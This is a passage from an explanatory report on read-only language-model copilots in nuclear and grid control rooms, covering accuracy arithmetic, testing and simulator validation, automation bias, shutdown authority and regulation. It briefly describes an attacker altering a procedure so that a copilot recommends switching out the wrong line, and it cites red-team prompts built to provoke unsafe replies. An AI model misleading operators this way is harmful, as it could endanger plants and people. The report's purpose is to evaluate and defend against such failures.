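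The formula also treats every wrong answer as equally harmful and equally easy to miss. In practice, the errors that are hardest to notice may also do the most harm. Suppose p = 0.9, m averages 0.3 and H averages 25. The formula gives a small gain of 0.9 − 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.10. If half the wrong answers are obvious and mild (m = 0.05, H = 5) and half are subtle and serious (m = 0.55, H = 45), the averages are the same, but the expected harm is 1.25 instead of 0.75, and the gain of 0.10 becomes a loss of 0.40.

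### The dispute over advice in emergencies

Advocates of real-time advice argue that the formula uses the wrong baseline for emergencies. Without a copilot, an operator doing routine work loses a few minutes, but an overloaded crew in an emergency may make a serious mistake. Choi and colleagues make this case for power grids, where operators may have to find the right rule among thousands of pages while a problem develops. They add that emergencies have become more common. NERC recorded 6 energy emergency alerts at the most serious level, which means an actual shortage of power, in 2017 and 25 in 2023.

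*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) provides good evidence that expert crews need help. It re-analyses recordings of five crews of licensed operators in the Halden simulator. The original researchers had designed the scenarios so that following the procedures would not be enough.

In one scenario, a small leak began in steam generator 2, and eight minutes later a larger one began in steam generator 3. The crew had to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material as the plant cooled. The large leak hid the signs of the small one, and radiation near generator 2 could plausibly have been "shine" from generator 3. All five crews released some radioactive material, and only two detected both leaks, one of them because a field operator called with the information.

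The case for advice depends on how often crews go wrong without it. Let q be the chance that an unaided crew makes the wrong decision. With a copilot, the crew goes wrong if the copilot is wrong and the crew either misses the error or catches it and then makes a mistake of its own. Ignoring delay, and assuming that the crew accepts every right answer, the copilot reduces mistakes when:

(1 − p)(m + (1 − m)q) < q

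If m = 0.3 and crews go wrong 30% of the time (q = 0.3), the copilot needs to be right about 41% of the time. If crews go wrong 1% of the time, it must be right about 97% of the time. Advocates can fairly say that a mediocre adviser may be better than none in the situations that crews handle worst. Three of the five crews in Andersen and colleagues' study missed the second leak, which would make q = 0.6. But the study doesn't show how often crews fail in real emergencies, because the scenario was unusually difficult and the simulated plant was not the crews' own.

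Critics reply that a copilot is likely to be least accurate in these situations. There may be no procedure for it to retrieve for a rare combination of faults. The exam that Hwang and colleagues used left out emergency procedures, so scores on it are not evidence about p in an emergency. The crew also has the least time to check the answer in these situations.

In the two leaks, a copilot would have had the same ambiguous readings as the crew and could easily have given the same explanation, shine from generator 3. Three crews already believed something close to that and would probably have taken the copilot's answer as confirmation. Here m is close to 1 and the condition above reduces to p > 1 − q, so the copilot would have to be right more often than the crew while using the same misleading evidence.

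In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), Andreas Bye of the Halden research project defines the control loop as everything that directly influences the plant in real time, including the operators. By this definition, a read-only copilot that advises operators is inside the loop, even though it can't send a command. The same model would be outside the loop if engineers used it to search reports of past events, because they would have time to think through the implications. If a plant later used that search to give live advice, it would move the model into the loop with little change to the software.

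Bye also contrasts an accuracy of 94%, which AI engineers might call good, with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control requires. At 94% accuracy, 6% of answers are wrong, so operators and backup systems together would have to catch all but one in 60,000 wrong answers to reach one failure in a million.

Advocates can reasonably reply that crews don't reach one in a million by themselves either, and that plants rely on automatic shutdown and backup systems to limit the results of crews' mistakes. Bye accepts that AI can sometimes be safe to use when the safety case rests on such systems instead of on the AI. But backup systems can't undo every mistake, and in the simulator they did not prevent the releases.

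The critics have the stronger case against live diagnoses and recommended actions, at least until someone has tested copilots with crews in simulated emergencies, but their case against more modest help is weaker. Bye asks whether a language model should present a final diagnosis or help operators explore possible causes, and the Halden crews suggest why this matters. Two crews suspected a second leak and sent someone to take samples, but never followed up on the results. A message such as "No result yet from the generator 2 sample" might have changed what they did. The crew could check it in seconds, and if it was wrong, they would only have made a needless phone call.

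Even this kind of help might fail. In another crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times that the crew test generator 2, but the supervisor believed something else and didn't act on the suggestion. A supervisor who doesn't act on advice from qualified colleagues in the same room may not act on a message on a screen either. The message would also compete for attention with everything else on the panels.

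### Simpler tools

A reminder about an overdue sample doesn't require a language model. An electronic log with a timer could provide it, and the wording would be the same every time. Several other uses have simpler alternatives that a plant should try first.

For a single alarm, a direct link to the response sheet may work better than any search. Engineers can set up each link once, and the operator can then open the current revision with one click. A link can still be wrong, but someone can test every link in advance, which nobody can do for every question that operators might type. An indexed search with filters for unit and revision covers most other lookups and displays the approved text directly.

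Computerised procedures track which step the crew is on, show live readings beside each step and can check whether the conditions for the next step hold. Some go beyond read-only access and carry out steps once the operator agrees. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* tested software of that kind with students working through an emergency procedure. The students rated their workload at about 22 on a 100-point scale, compared with 31 for students in an earlier study without automation. The software may not explain the whole difference, because these students worked alone and the earlier ones worked in crews of three.

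During an upset, improving the alarms could help operators more than explaining poor alarms better. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, sorting the alarms by importance seemed to reduce failures during the alarm flood, while the AI aid made no significant difference. Shorter messages may help too. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch 24 changing numbers from four drones while a voice announced problems. One version of the alerts named every problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other left out details that listeners could fill in from an earlier briefing, which left time for other announcements. People with the shorter alerts detected more problems and detected them sooner.

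That assistant used a mathematical model of what each listener knew and never gave a false alert. In a plant with several identical pumps, if a message left out the pump's name, an operator could guess wrong and stop the wrong one. Control-room messages can still be short, but they should always name the equipment.

A copilot is most useful for questions that nobody could have prepared for. For example, an engineer may want to know whether any pump of a certain type has started vibrating after a filter change, and the evidence may be in a dozen log entries that each describe the problem differently. No alarm links to those entries, and a keyword search would probably miss some of them. The engineer can read each entry the copilot finds, and usually has until the next day to do it.

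## What testing and supervision does a copilot need?

Nobody can test a copilot on every question operators might type, so a plant has to judge it from a sample and keep checking it after release. The proposal for the copilot should define a task specific enough to test, such as "Find the alarm response sheet in force for unit 1 and quote its limits" rather than "Help operators with alarms". Testers can then work out which documents to load, what to ask and what counts as a wrong answer. The proposal should also describe how operators do the job now because, as Boring and colleagues warn, evaluation cannot make up for a poorly understood workflow.

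### The GAINE framework

Idaho National Laboratory's framework for planning these tests is called Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation, or GAINE. Boring and colleagues divide a model's life into four phases: preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it as a working system, and monitoring it in use. Each phase has three kinds of check. Verification asks whether the developers built the thing correctly, validation asks whether it works for its purpose, and benchmarking compares it with something else. For a copilot that answers from alarm response sheets, the twelve resulting questions could look like this:

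| Phase | Verification | Validation | Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the converted text match the approved sheets? | Do the sheets cover what operators ask about? | Is coverage as good as in the existing document system? |
| Development | Does the filter exclude obsolete revisions? | Are the answers to operators' questions right? | Is this version better than the last one? |
| Deployment | Does the finished system stay within its permissions? | Can crews use it safely on shift? | Do crews do better with it than with ordinary search? |
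| Monitoring | Does it still pass its tests after a change? | Do operators still catch its mistakes? | Has its accuracy drifted since release? |

Each check has an automated form and a human one, which makes 24 families of test. Software can compare thousands of answers with an answer key, but experts have to judge answers that have no objective key. A team can run fewer tests where the risk is low, as with a narrow office tool.

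GAINE helps a team notice when it has forgotten a kind of test. Boring and colleagues leave metrics and pass marks to future guidance, so a team could fill every box with a weak test. Their two worked examples show how to classify tests, but not that copilots tested this way make fewer mistakes.

### Documents and questions

A plant should check the documents before it tests any answers, because a copilot may accurately quote a document that contains a wrong number. One person should control which files enter the collection and which revision is in force. If the plant has 500 alarm response sheets, someone who spends a minute on each can compare every trip limit in the converted text with the original in about eight hours. Older records take more work. Idaho National Laboratory is digitising the records of 52 historic research reactors, many of which predate standard categories, so experts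 have to review and classify them before automated checks can begin.

Operators should prepare the test questions, since they know how people phrase things on shift and which procedures cause confusion. One set should be a random sample of real operator questions from shift records. The other should be deliberately difficult. Some of the difficult questions should have no answer in the documents. A simple way to create one is to remove pump C's sheet from the test copy and ask for the pump's trip limit. The only correct reply is then that the copilot can't find it. Others should be traps, such as a question about pump B while revision 6 is still in the archive, or one that wrongly assumes a valve is shut.

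When testing a copilot, operators shouldn't leave out questions that look easy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, analysed 22 language models on a difficult science test and found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

The developers shouldn't see the final test. If they do, they can adjust the search and the prompt until the copilot passes those particular questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme from July 2026 that withholds its test data from model developers, partly because test questions that leak into training inflate the scores. A plant could give its developers half the questions and keep the other half for the release decision. A failed question that the developers have used to repair the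 copilot can still confirm the repair, but it no longer gives a fair estimate of accuracy.

Scoring should reflect how much harm each wrong answer could do. Suppose one copilot answers 97 of 100 questions correctly but gives three wrong trip limits, while another answers 94 correctly and declines the other six. The second scores lower but is much safer. A plant could decide in advance that a single wrong answer in the most serious class blocks a copilot's release, whatever its average score. By contrast, the reactor operators' exam that Hwang and colleagues used has an 80% pass mark, which allows one wrong answer in five on any subject.

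### What a clean test proves

Suppose a copilot answers all n test questions correctly. If its true error rate is e and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With no errors in 300 answers, the test supports an error rate below 1%, and with none in 3,000, a rate below 0.1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

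A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 300 questions supports an error rate below 1.6%. Demonstrating the failure rate of one in a million that Bye cites for nuclear process control would take three million answers without an error, and no plant will run a test that large.

The usual error bar, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the fraction of correct answers and n is the number of questions, is misleading for small tests. It is zero when every answer is right, so 20 correct answers out of 20 would imply that the copilot is never wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other intervals for small tests. In its simulations, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

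Each claim about the error rate also needs a bound calculated from the questions it covers. If a test has 1,000 clean answers but only 100 of them concern trip limits, it supports an error rate below 0.3% overall and below 3% for trip limits. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 3/n bound applies to the wider population only if the test questions are a random sample of it. The operators' first set can be such a sample, but the traps can't, because the operators chose them for their difficulty.

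Similar questions weaken the result because they tend to succeed or fail together. Ten rewordings of a question about pump B mostly test whether the search finds one sheet. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of questions in each group and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. If a test has 300 questions, five on each of 60 sheets, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The 300 questions then count as about 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no errors, since every result is the same. They have to take it from an earlier test or, more cautiously, count each sheet as one question, which gives a bound of 3/60 = 5%.

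The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. GridCoPilot's 64 correct database queries are a more extreme case because they repeated only two patterns. If the queries were independent, they would support an error rate below about 5%. If each pattern always succeeds or fails as a whole, the test has just two independent results, and the exact upper bound on the error rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. The appropriate bound lies somewhere between 5% and 78%.

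Testers should also ask the same question more than once, because answers vary by chance. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested models on prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. For one model, 4,923 prompts produced no unsafe reply in five attempts each, but 790 of them produced at least one when the researchers ran each prompt 150 times. Operators' questions may produce errors at different rates, but a few attempts can still miss a rare error. If a copilot answers a question about a trip limit wrongly 2% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that five attempts will all be correct. Repeated attempts measure how reliably the copilot answers one question, so they don't count as extra questions in the 3/n formula.

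### Crews in a simulator

A copilot can pass all these tests and still mislead a crew. Nuclear control-room designers test people and equipment together using integrated system validation, a method the NRC sets out in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012). Crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator to show whether the equipment, software, procedures and people together keep the plant safe. An earlier NRC report describes the method's purpose as using the tests to defensibly infer performance in actual operation.

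Much of the guidance is about making that inference fair. The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design. The participants should be licensed operators rather than trainers or engineers, and the organisers shouldn't pick crews known for performing well. Participants train on scenarios other than the test ones until their performance stops improving. The simulator has to reproduce the plant's delays, which for a copilot would include its response time and the age of its data.

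Each scenario needs pass/fail measures for the design and diagnostic measures that help explain the result. If the copilot quotes pump B's obsolete limit, the pass/fail measure could be whether the crew stops the pump in time, and a diagnostic measure would be whether anyone opened revision 7. The evaluators also record omission and commission errors.

The NRC guide calls for validation when a change to the plant alters operators' tasks or workload, or could make the existing displays and procedures harder to use. A copilot that recommends actions to a crew would probably meet these criteria, while document search in an engineering office is unlikely to. GAINE's closest equivalent is its user and workflow test at deployment, which Boring and colleagues describe only in outline. In many of GAINE's other human checks, experts judge the model's output, but an expert spotting a wrong limit at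 a desk doesn't show that a busy operator would spot it. A copilot for live use therefore needs both expert review of its output and validation with operators.

Evaluators should plant wrong answers among mostly correct ones in the scenarios, including some that omit a caution. The same crews should also work through comparable scenarios using ordinary document search, in an order that varies between crews.

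Such a trial can measure the miss rate only roughly. If crews catch all 20 planted errors, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still 14%, even if the results are independent. They probably aren't, because a crew that has found one planted error will start looking for more. The first error each crew meets is therefore the most informative. The NRC guide advises evaluators to allow a margin because performance varies more in real operation, and to document the test's limits, such as the lack of pressure on a simulator crew to keep the plant producing.

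### Helping operators catch mistakes

Designers have proposed several ways to help people catch wrong answers, but little of the evidence comes from control rooms. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) reviews experiments from medicine and aviation to advise on using AI in nuclear regulatory reviews, which take months. His recommendations are sensible, but he reports the experiments at second hand and tests none of the measures himself.

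One proposal is to show the approved source passage first and the copilot's answer below it. This makes checking easier, though apparently no one has published a test of this order with operators. An AI's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for the source passage. In a randomised study that Stein describes, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. A source passage should do better because it can contradict the answer, but it won't always be enough, since students in the life-support experiment overlooked contradictory readings they had opened.

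Marking the copilot's output with its own colour and a label such as "Copilot, data from 14:02" is meant to solve the narrower problem of telling its figures from live readings. For example, the copilot might quote a vibration of 8.1 mm/s from the historian while the panel shows 9.4. The NRC guide warns of similar conflicts when a plant keeps old and new displays side by side. Stein also recommends making AI findings less prominent than the evidence for them. Neither source reports a test in which such marking helped people catch more mistakes.

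Stein recommends that a qualified person form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's answer, but only for findings that matter to safety. This should reduce the answer's influence on what the person looks for, but it doesn't prevent them from abandoning a correct judgement. In the clinical studies that Stein cites, clinicians replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after advice from a computer in between 6% and 11% of consultations. In a simulator, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. A written first assessment is still useful if a disagreement with the AI triggers a rule, such as requiring the operator to open the controlled document. During an upset, the operator may not have time to write one.

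Displaying uncertainty has some support from the work of Steyvers and colleagues, who matched a model's wording to its internal confidence. For nuclear work, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, describe experiments on colour-coded confidence that were still under way, with no results yet. A display of this kind can appear to work when it has only made people more suspicious. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a method that can separate the two effects. In signal detection theory, the measure d′ compares how often a person accepts right and wrong answers:

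d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. Suppose that operators without the colours accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Their d′ is then 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. With the colours they accept 80% and 30%, and d′ is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36. The miss rate has halved, but the operators are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They reject more of both, including four times as many right answers.

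Practice with wrong answers has the best evidence. Manzey and colleagues describe experiments that support it, and according to Stein, training with deliberate failures in aviation reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The benefit probably fades, so plants would have to repeat the exercises.

Any of these measures can add work at a bad moment. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues) describes two NRC simulator studies that compared software that waits for the operator's consent with more automated software that acts unless the operator objects. The more automated software did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it, especially in simpler tasks. Neither version was a read-only copilot, so the result may not apply to one. The studies also found some effects in physiological measurements, such as brain activity, that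 did not appear in participants' own ratings, so asking operators whether a copilot saves effort is not a sufficient test.

### After release

The log should record every question and answer, along with the passages retrieved and the versions of the model, prompt and documents used. An investigator can then find out whether the search or the model caused a mistake. Operators also need a quick way to report errors, ideally a one-click button beside the answer.

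Reports include only the errors that someone noticed, so an expert should also review a random sample. Suppose a copilot gives 2,000 answers in a month. The expert looks up the correct answers to 200 of the questions before reading the copilot's replies, and finds that four of the replies were wrong. That suggests about 40 wrong answers in the whole month. If operators reported 25 of them, about 15 went unreported. Operators may have noticed some of those 15, so the miss rate is at most about 38% (15/40). Four errors are too few for a firm estimate, so the plant would need to combine samples from several months.

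Stein suggests tracking how often people accept or change the AI's output, how thoroughly they check it, and how many deliberately inserted errors they find in blind tests. If operators correct the copilot less often than before, they may have become careless or the copilot may have improved, and blind tests help show which. Staff in a regulatory review have time to remove an inserted error before anyone relies on it, but a wrong limit planted in a live control room would create the danger the test is meant to prevent. Plants should therefore run these tests in a simulator.

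The plant should retest the copilot after any change to the model, the prompt or the documents, though Boring and colleagues accept a smaller set of tests for a minor update. Total scores can hide what has changed. If the old and new models each answer 294 of 300 questions correctly but miss different ones, the new model gets six questions wrong that the old one got right, and operators may have come to rely on those answers. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which would reveal this. A document change can also alter the answer key. For example, 11 mm/s was the right limit for pump B until revision 7 came into force. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the plant should insist on a fixed version or run a short test every day in case the supplier has changed it.

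One named person should own the copilot and have the authority to switch it off. The plant should set the conditions for doing so beforehand. For example, one confirmed wrong trip limit could suspend all answers about limits until someone finds the cause. A shift supervisor should also be able to switch the copilot off without waiting for the owner. Switching it off is practical only if the crew can work without it, so crews need regular drills with it off. Stein adds that the ordinary search tools, data and manual procedures have to remain available.

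### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Human approval protects against a copilot's mistakes only if the person clicking "accept" has a chance of noticing them, though developers often cite approval itself as the protection. During the Iraq war in 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the automated system had classified them as threats, and three people died. Stein cites an analysis that blames training that put too little emphasis on checking the classification independently, and unwarranted trust in that classification. It traces the problem to the system's development, the training and the organisation's culture as well as to the crews.

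Approval works as a control only if the operator has enough time, independent information and authority. If opening pump B's controlled sheet takes 90 seconds and the pump will fail in 60, the operator's approval adds no protection. If the sheet can be opened only through the copilot, even an operator with plenty of time may get revision 6 again. An operator who finds the correct limit must also be free to act on it. Stein warns that schedule pressure or damage to their reputation can discourage people from challenging an AI's findings, even where the rules require independent review.

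According to Stein, experiments found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. A plant should therefore name the person who checks each important answer, instead of relying on the whole crew.

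A plant can test whether crew approval is a real safeguard by having the copilot give a wrong answer in a simulator exercise with the normal crew, chain of command and time limit. If crews can't reject the answer in time, the plant shouldn't count their approval as protection, and should limit the copilot to questions that leave enough time to check its answers.

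## What do regulators and security agencies require?

Three sets of binding rules could apply to a read-only copilot: the cyber-security standards for the North American grid, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations for US reactors, and the European Union's AI Act. Only the AI Act was written with AI in mind. The most specific advice about language models near industrial equipment comes from security agencies and equipment suppliers, but plants don't have to follow it.

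### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025, including CISA, Australia's ASD, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber-security centres of the UK and Canada. The guidance covers read-only copilots, even those that run on the office network and use only exported data. But it is voluntary and doesn't override existing legal duties.

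CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to ask first whether an established tool would meet the need. If a plant still wants AI, they advise pushing data out to the AI system rather than giving the system lasting access to the control network.

The plant also needs a way to keep running without the AI. The agencies recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to conventional systems, and adding steps for bypassing the AI to existing safety and incident procedures. Operators should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses, and should know what to do when the output is wrong.

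The plant should log the AI system's inputs and outputs under the system's own identity, separate from that of any person or other machine. If a copilot read the historian through an engineer's account, an investigator couldn't tell the copilot's queries from the engineer's. The agencies also want contracts to require suppliers to disclose where the model runs and how they use the plant's data, report any sign that the model can give improper advice, and let the plant turn AI features off.

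For AI systems that only advise, the agencies suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. This suits their two examples, which both concern predictive maintenance. One aims to detect generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time for a review, but an operator with an overloaded line has no time for one.

### Does following advice count as letting the copilot decide?

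The agencies don't define what it means to "make" a safety decision. On a narrow reading, a copilot makes a decision only if its output takes effect without a person's agreement, so a read-only copilot can never make one. Parts of the guidance support this reading, since the agencies list recommendations to operators among the possible uses of AI and ask for a human in the loop for critical actions.

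On a broader reading, the copilot makes the decision if the operator has no real chance to do anything except follow its advice. The agencies' reasons for the warning suggest this reading. One is that a hallucination could give operators false information to decide with, which can happen even when the copilot only advises. Another is that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

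The broader reading fits the experimental evidence better. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis even though they had the final say on the repair. A plant could apply this reading by asking whether the operator could reach the decision in the time available without the copilot's answer. An operator who asks the copilot for pump B's trip limit and then reads it in the controlled sheet has made the decision. If the pump will fail before anyone can open the sheet, the copilot has in effect made the decision, even if the operator carries it out. On this reading, the guidance would allow most document lookup but advise against basing a safety decision on a live diagnosis that nobody has time to check.

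### Power grids and the 15-minute test

NERC writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which protect the computers that run the grid. They become binding on US utilities once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In November 2024, NERC also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, but it doesn't impose any requirements on utilities. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about the CIP standards since 2013, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that they don't mention generative AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before it was important.

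Whether the standards cover a copilot depends largely on the definition of a BES Cyber Asset. BES stands for Bulk Electric System, roughly the high-voltage grid and its larger power stations. NARUC's *Core Sector*, a glossary from the association of US state utility regulators, reproduces the definition. A computer meets it if losing, degrading or misusing that computer would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. This applies even if a second line or transformer would take over from the affected one. FERC quoted the test in the Federal Register (2013), long before operator copilots existed.

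If a copilot that recommends remedies for overloaded lines stopped working, the operators would go back to the written procedures, and the grid would probably be unharmed. But an attacker could misuse the copilot by altering a procedure so that it recommended switching out the wrong line. An operator who followed that recommendation after five minutes could cause an overload well within the 15-minute limit. CAISO's Genie would probably pass the test when it reviews the next day's outages, because a mistake would take hours to have an effect.

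Alrich argues that if an authorised person follows a language model's advice, the model itself has no impact on the grid within 15 minutes, so none of the CIP requirements apply to it. He sees a security risk only if people trust AI so much that they obey it blindly. NERC's auditors don't have to accept his interpretation.

There are good reasons to doubt it. The same experiment showed that people can follow wrong advice without being blindly obedient. Alarm displays and contingency analysis, like a copilot, affect the grid mainly through the operator, and NERC's guidance on classifying computers has listed both among the functions that utilities should consider. If an alarm display that shows false information can meet the test, a copilot that gives a false recommendation might meet it too. The case for including a copilot is strongest when operators use it to choose an action in real time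 and weakest when they use it to find documents.

A copilot can also come under the CIP standards because of where it runs. The standards require utilities to draw an electronic security perimeter around their more important control systems. Other computers connected inside that perimeter must meet many of the same requirements, whatever the result of the 15-minute test. A copilot on the control network would therefore be covered even if it only searched manuals.

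Utilities also have to protect details of their control systems that would help an attacker, even when those details are on a copilot's server. Folkerth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and CIP*, advised utilities to keep such information under tight control and to block outside AI services from control networks. He also recommended blocking these services from business computers inside control centres, to prevent accidental leaks. Folkerth is a consultant at ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC's standards. His advice isn't binding, and the rules on outside services have been under revision since he wrote.

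Energy Central's *AI and critical infrastructure* proposes stricter future rules under which an AI model could only advise a person, and only when that person faced no time limit. If time limits set by the equipment or by NERC's own rules counted, the proposal would rule out advice on the most dangerous overloads, which operators have to fix within a set time of no more than 30 minutes. Advocates of copilots expect the most benefit in these same cases.

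NERC's standards are changing, though mostly for reasons unrelated to copilots. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 modified ones. The changes make it easier for utilities to run several virtual computers on shared hardware, which could affect a copilot that shares a server with control software. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 April 2028, but the rule it describes (the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026) seems to give 1 July 2028. FERC (2026) also approved an updated definition of "control center".

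NERC is considering a larger change, to standards based on objectives instead of particular hardware, mainly because utilities increasingly use cloud services (Morgan Lewis, *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Such standards could suit copilots better, since a utility might have to show that a false answer can't disrupt the grid, wherever the model runs. NERC's review of the risks to the grid came out in January 2026 (summarised in Georgoulis, *CIP Roadmap*). In a survey connected with that work, supply-chain attacks ranked first among the risks and attacks on AI tools ranked 18th, according to slides from Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas. AI-specific rules may therefore not be NERC's first priority.

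### US nuclear plants

The NRC regulates a copilot mainly through its rules on changing a plant. Under section 50.59 of its regulations, a plant can change equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis report without asking the NRC first, as long as its technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. These include causing a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, and creating the possibility of a new type of accident.

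An office tool that searches old licensing documents probably wouldn't change anything in the safety analysis report, but a copilot that became part of the crew's response to alarms might. The plant would then have to consider the effects of a wrong answer, such as one that leads the crew to stop a working safety pump. The plant makes this assessment itself, and NRC inspectors can examine its reasoning afterwards.

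Other rules apply whether or not the plant needs approval for the change. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a reactor's controls, so a copilot may not, but an operator who moves them on a copilot's advice still complies with the rule. The NRC's cyber-security rule requires plants to protect digital systems connected with safety, security and emergency response. A copilot that can only read from such a system may still need protection if tampering with the copilot could harm one of those functions.

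The NRC's human-factors guide recommends validation with crews when a change affects their work, but it is less binding than these regulations. NRC staff use it to review applications, and a plant can propose another way to meet the underlying requirements. If a plant concludes under section 50.59 that a copilot needs no approval, the NRC may never review the human-factors evidence before crews start using it. This is a weakness because a copilot can change how crews decide to operate pumps and valves without changing the equipment itself.

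The NRC set out its approach to AI in a strategic plan for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The plan sketches four levels of AI use:

1. AI provides insight or guidance that would not affect the plant's safety or control.
2. AI makes recommendations that could affect safety or control, and a person vets them and carries them out.
3. AI makes decisions and operates equipment under human oversight.
4. AI operates without human intervention.

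A read-only copilot could belong to either of the first two levels, depending on the question. It is at level 1 when an engineer asks for an old maintenance report and at level 2 when an operator asks which pump to stop. Under the plan, scrutiny is expected to increase with each level, so advice would receive more of it than document retrieval, but the plan imposes no requirements on plants. The binding rules may also change soon, because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months.

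### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This list clearly covers power grids. It doesn't include oil refineries or particle accelerators, although other parts of the Act could cover AI built into their machinery.

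The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, its introductory notes describe systems that directly protect the equipment or people's safety, such as water-pressure monitoring. A copilot that warns grid operators of dangerous overloads fits this description quite well, even if it can't operate a switch, while one that finds maintenance records would seldom fit. A copilot that explains alarms is in between, and its classification may depend on whether operators use the explanations to respond to danger or to learn afterwards what happened.

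Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its supplier describes in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier that advertises safer operation would therefore find it harder to argue that its copilot has no safety function.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions, and meets one of four conditions. Two of these are performing a narrow procedural task and preparing for someone else's assessment. Sorting outage requests by region would be a narrow task, and collecting documents for a reviewer would be preparation. But if the copilot leaves risky requests unflagged and the reviewer then skips them, it has influenced which problems anyone considers. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system.

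The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Automation bias is the main danger of a read-only copilot. But awareness alone is weak protection, so to meet the purpose of the requirement, a supplier would need evidence that operators catch the copilot's errors in use.

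These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### The suppliers' bright line

Equipment suppliers have proposed their own limit on generative AI, which includes language models. The briefing *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) supports research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC. It came from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for control engineers, but isn't an official ISA position. The group included members from suppliers such as Honeywell, ABB and Schneider Electric, and from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory.

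The proposal sorts uses by how critical the controlled system is:

| Criticality | The briefing's examples | What generative AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Safety-related nuclear systems, high-impact grid systems | Guide the operator, who decides |
| Middle | Nuclear systems important to safety, medium-impact grid systems | Suggest specific actions, and the operator decides |
| Lowest | Balance of plant, low-impact grid systems | Take limited actions by itself |

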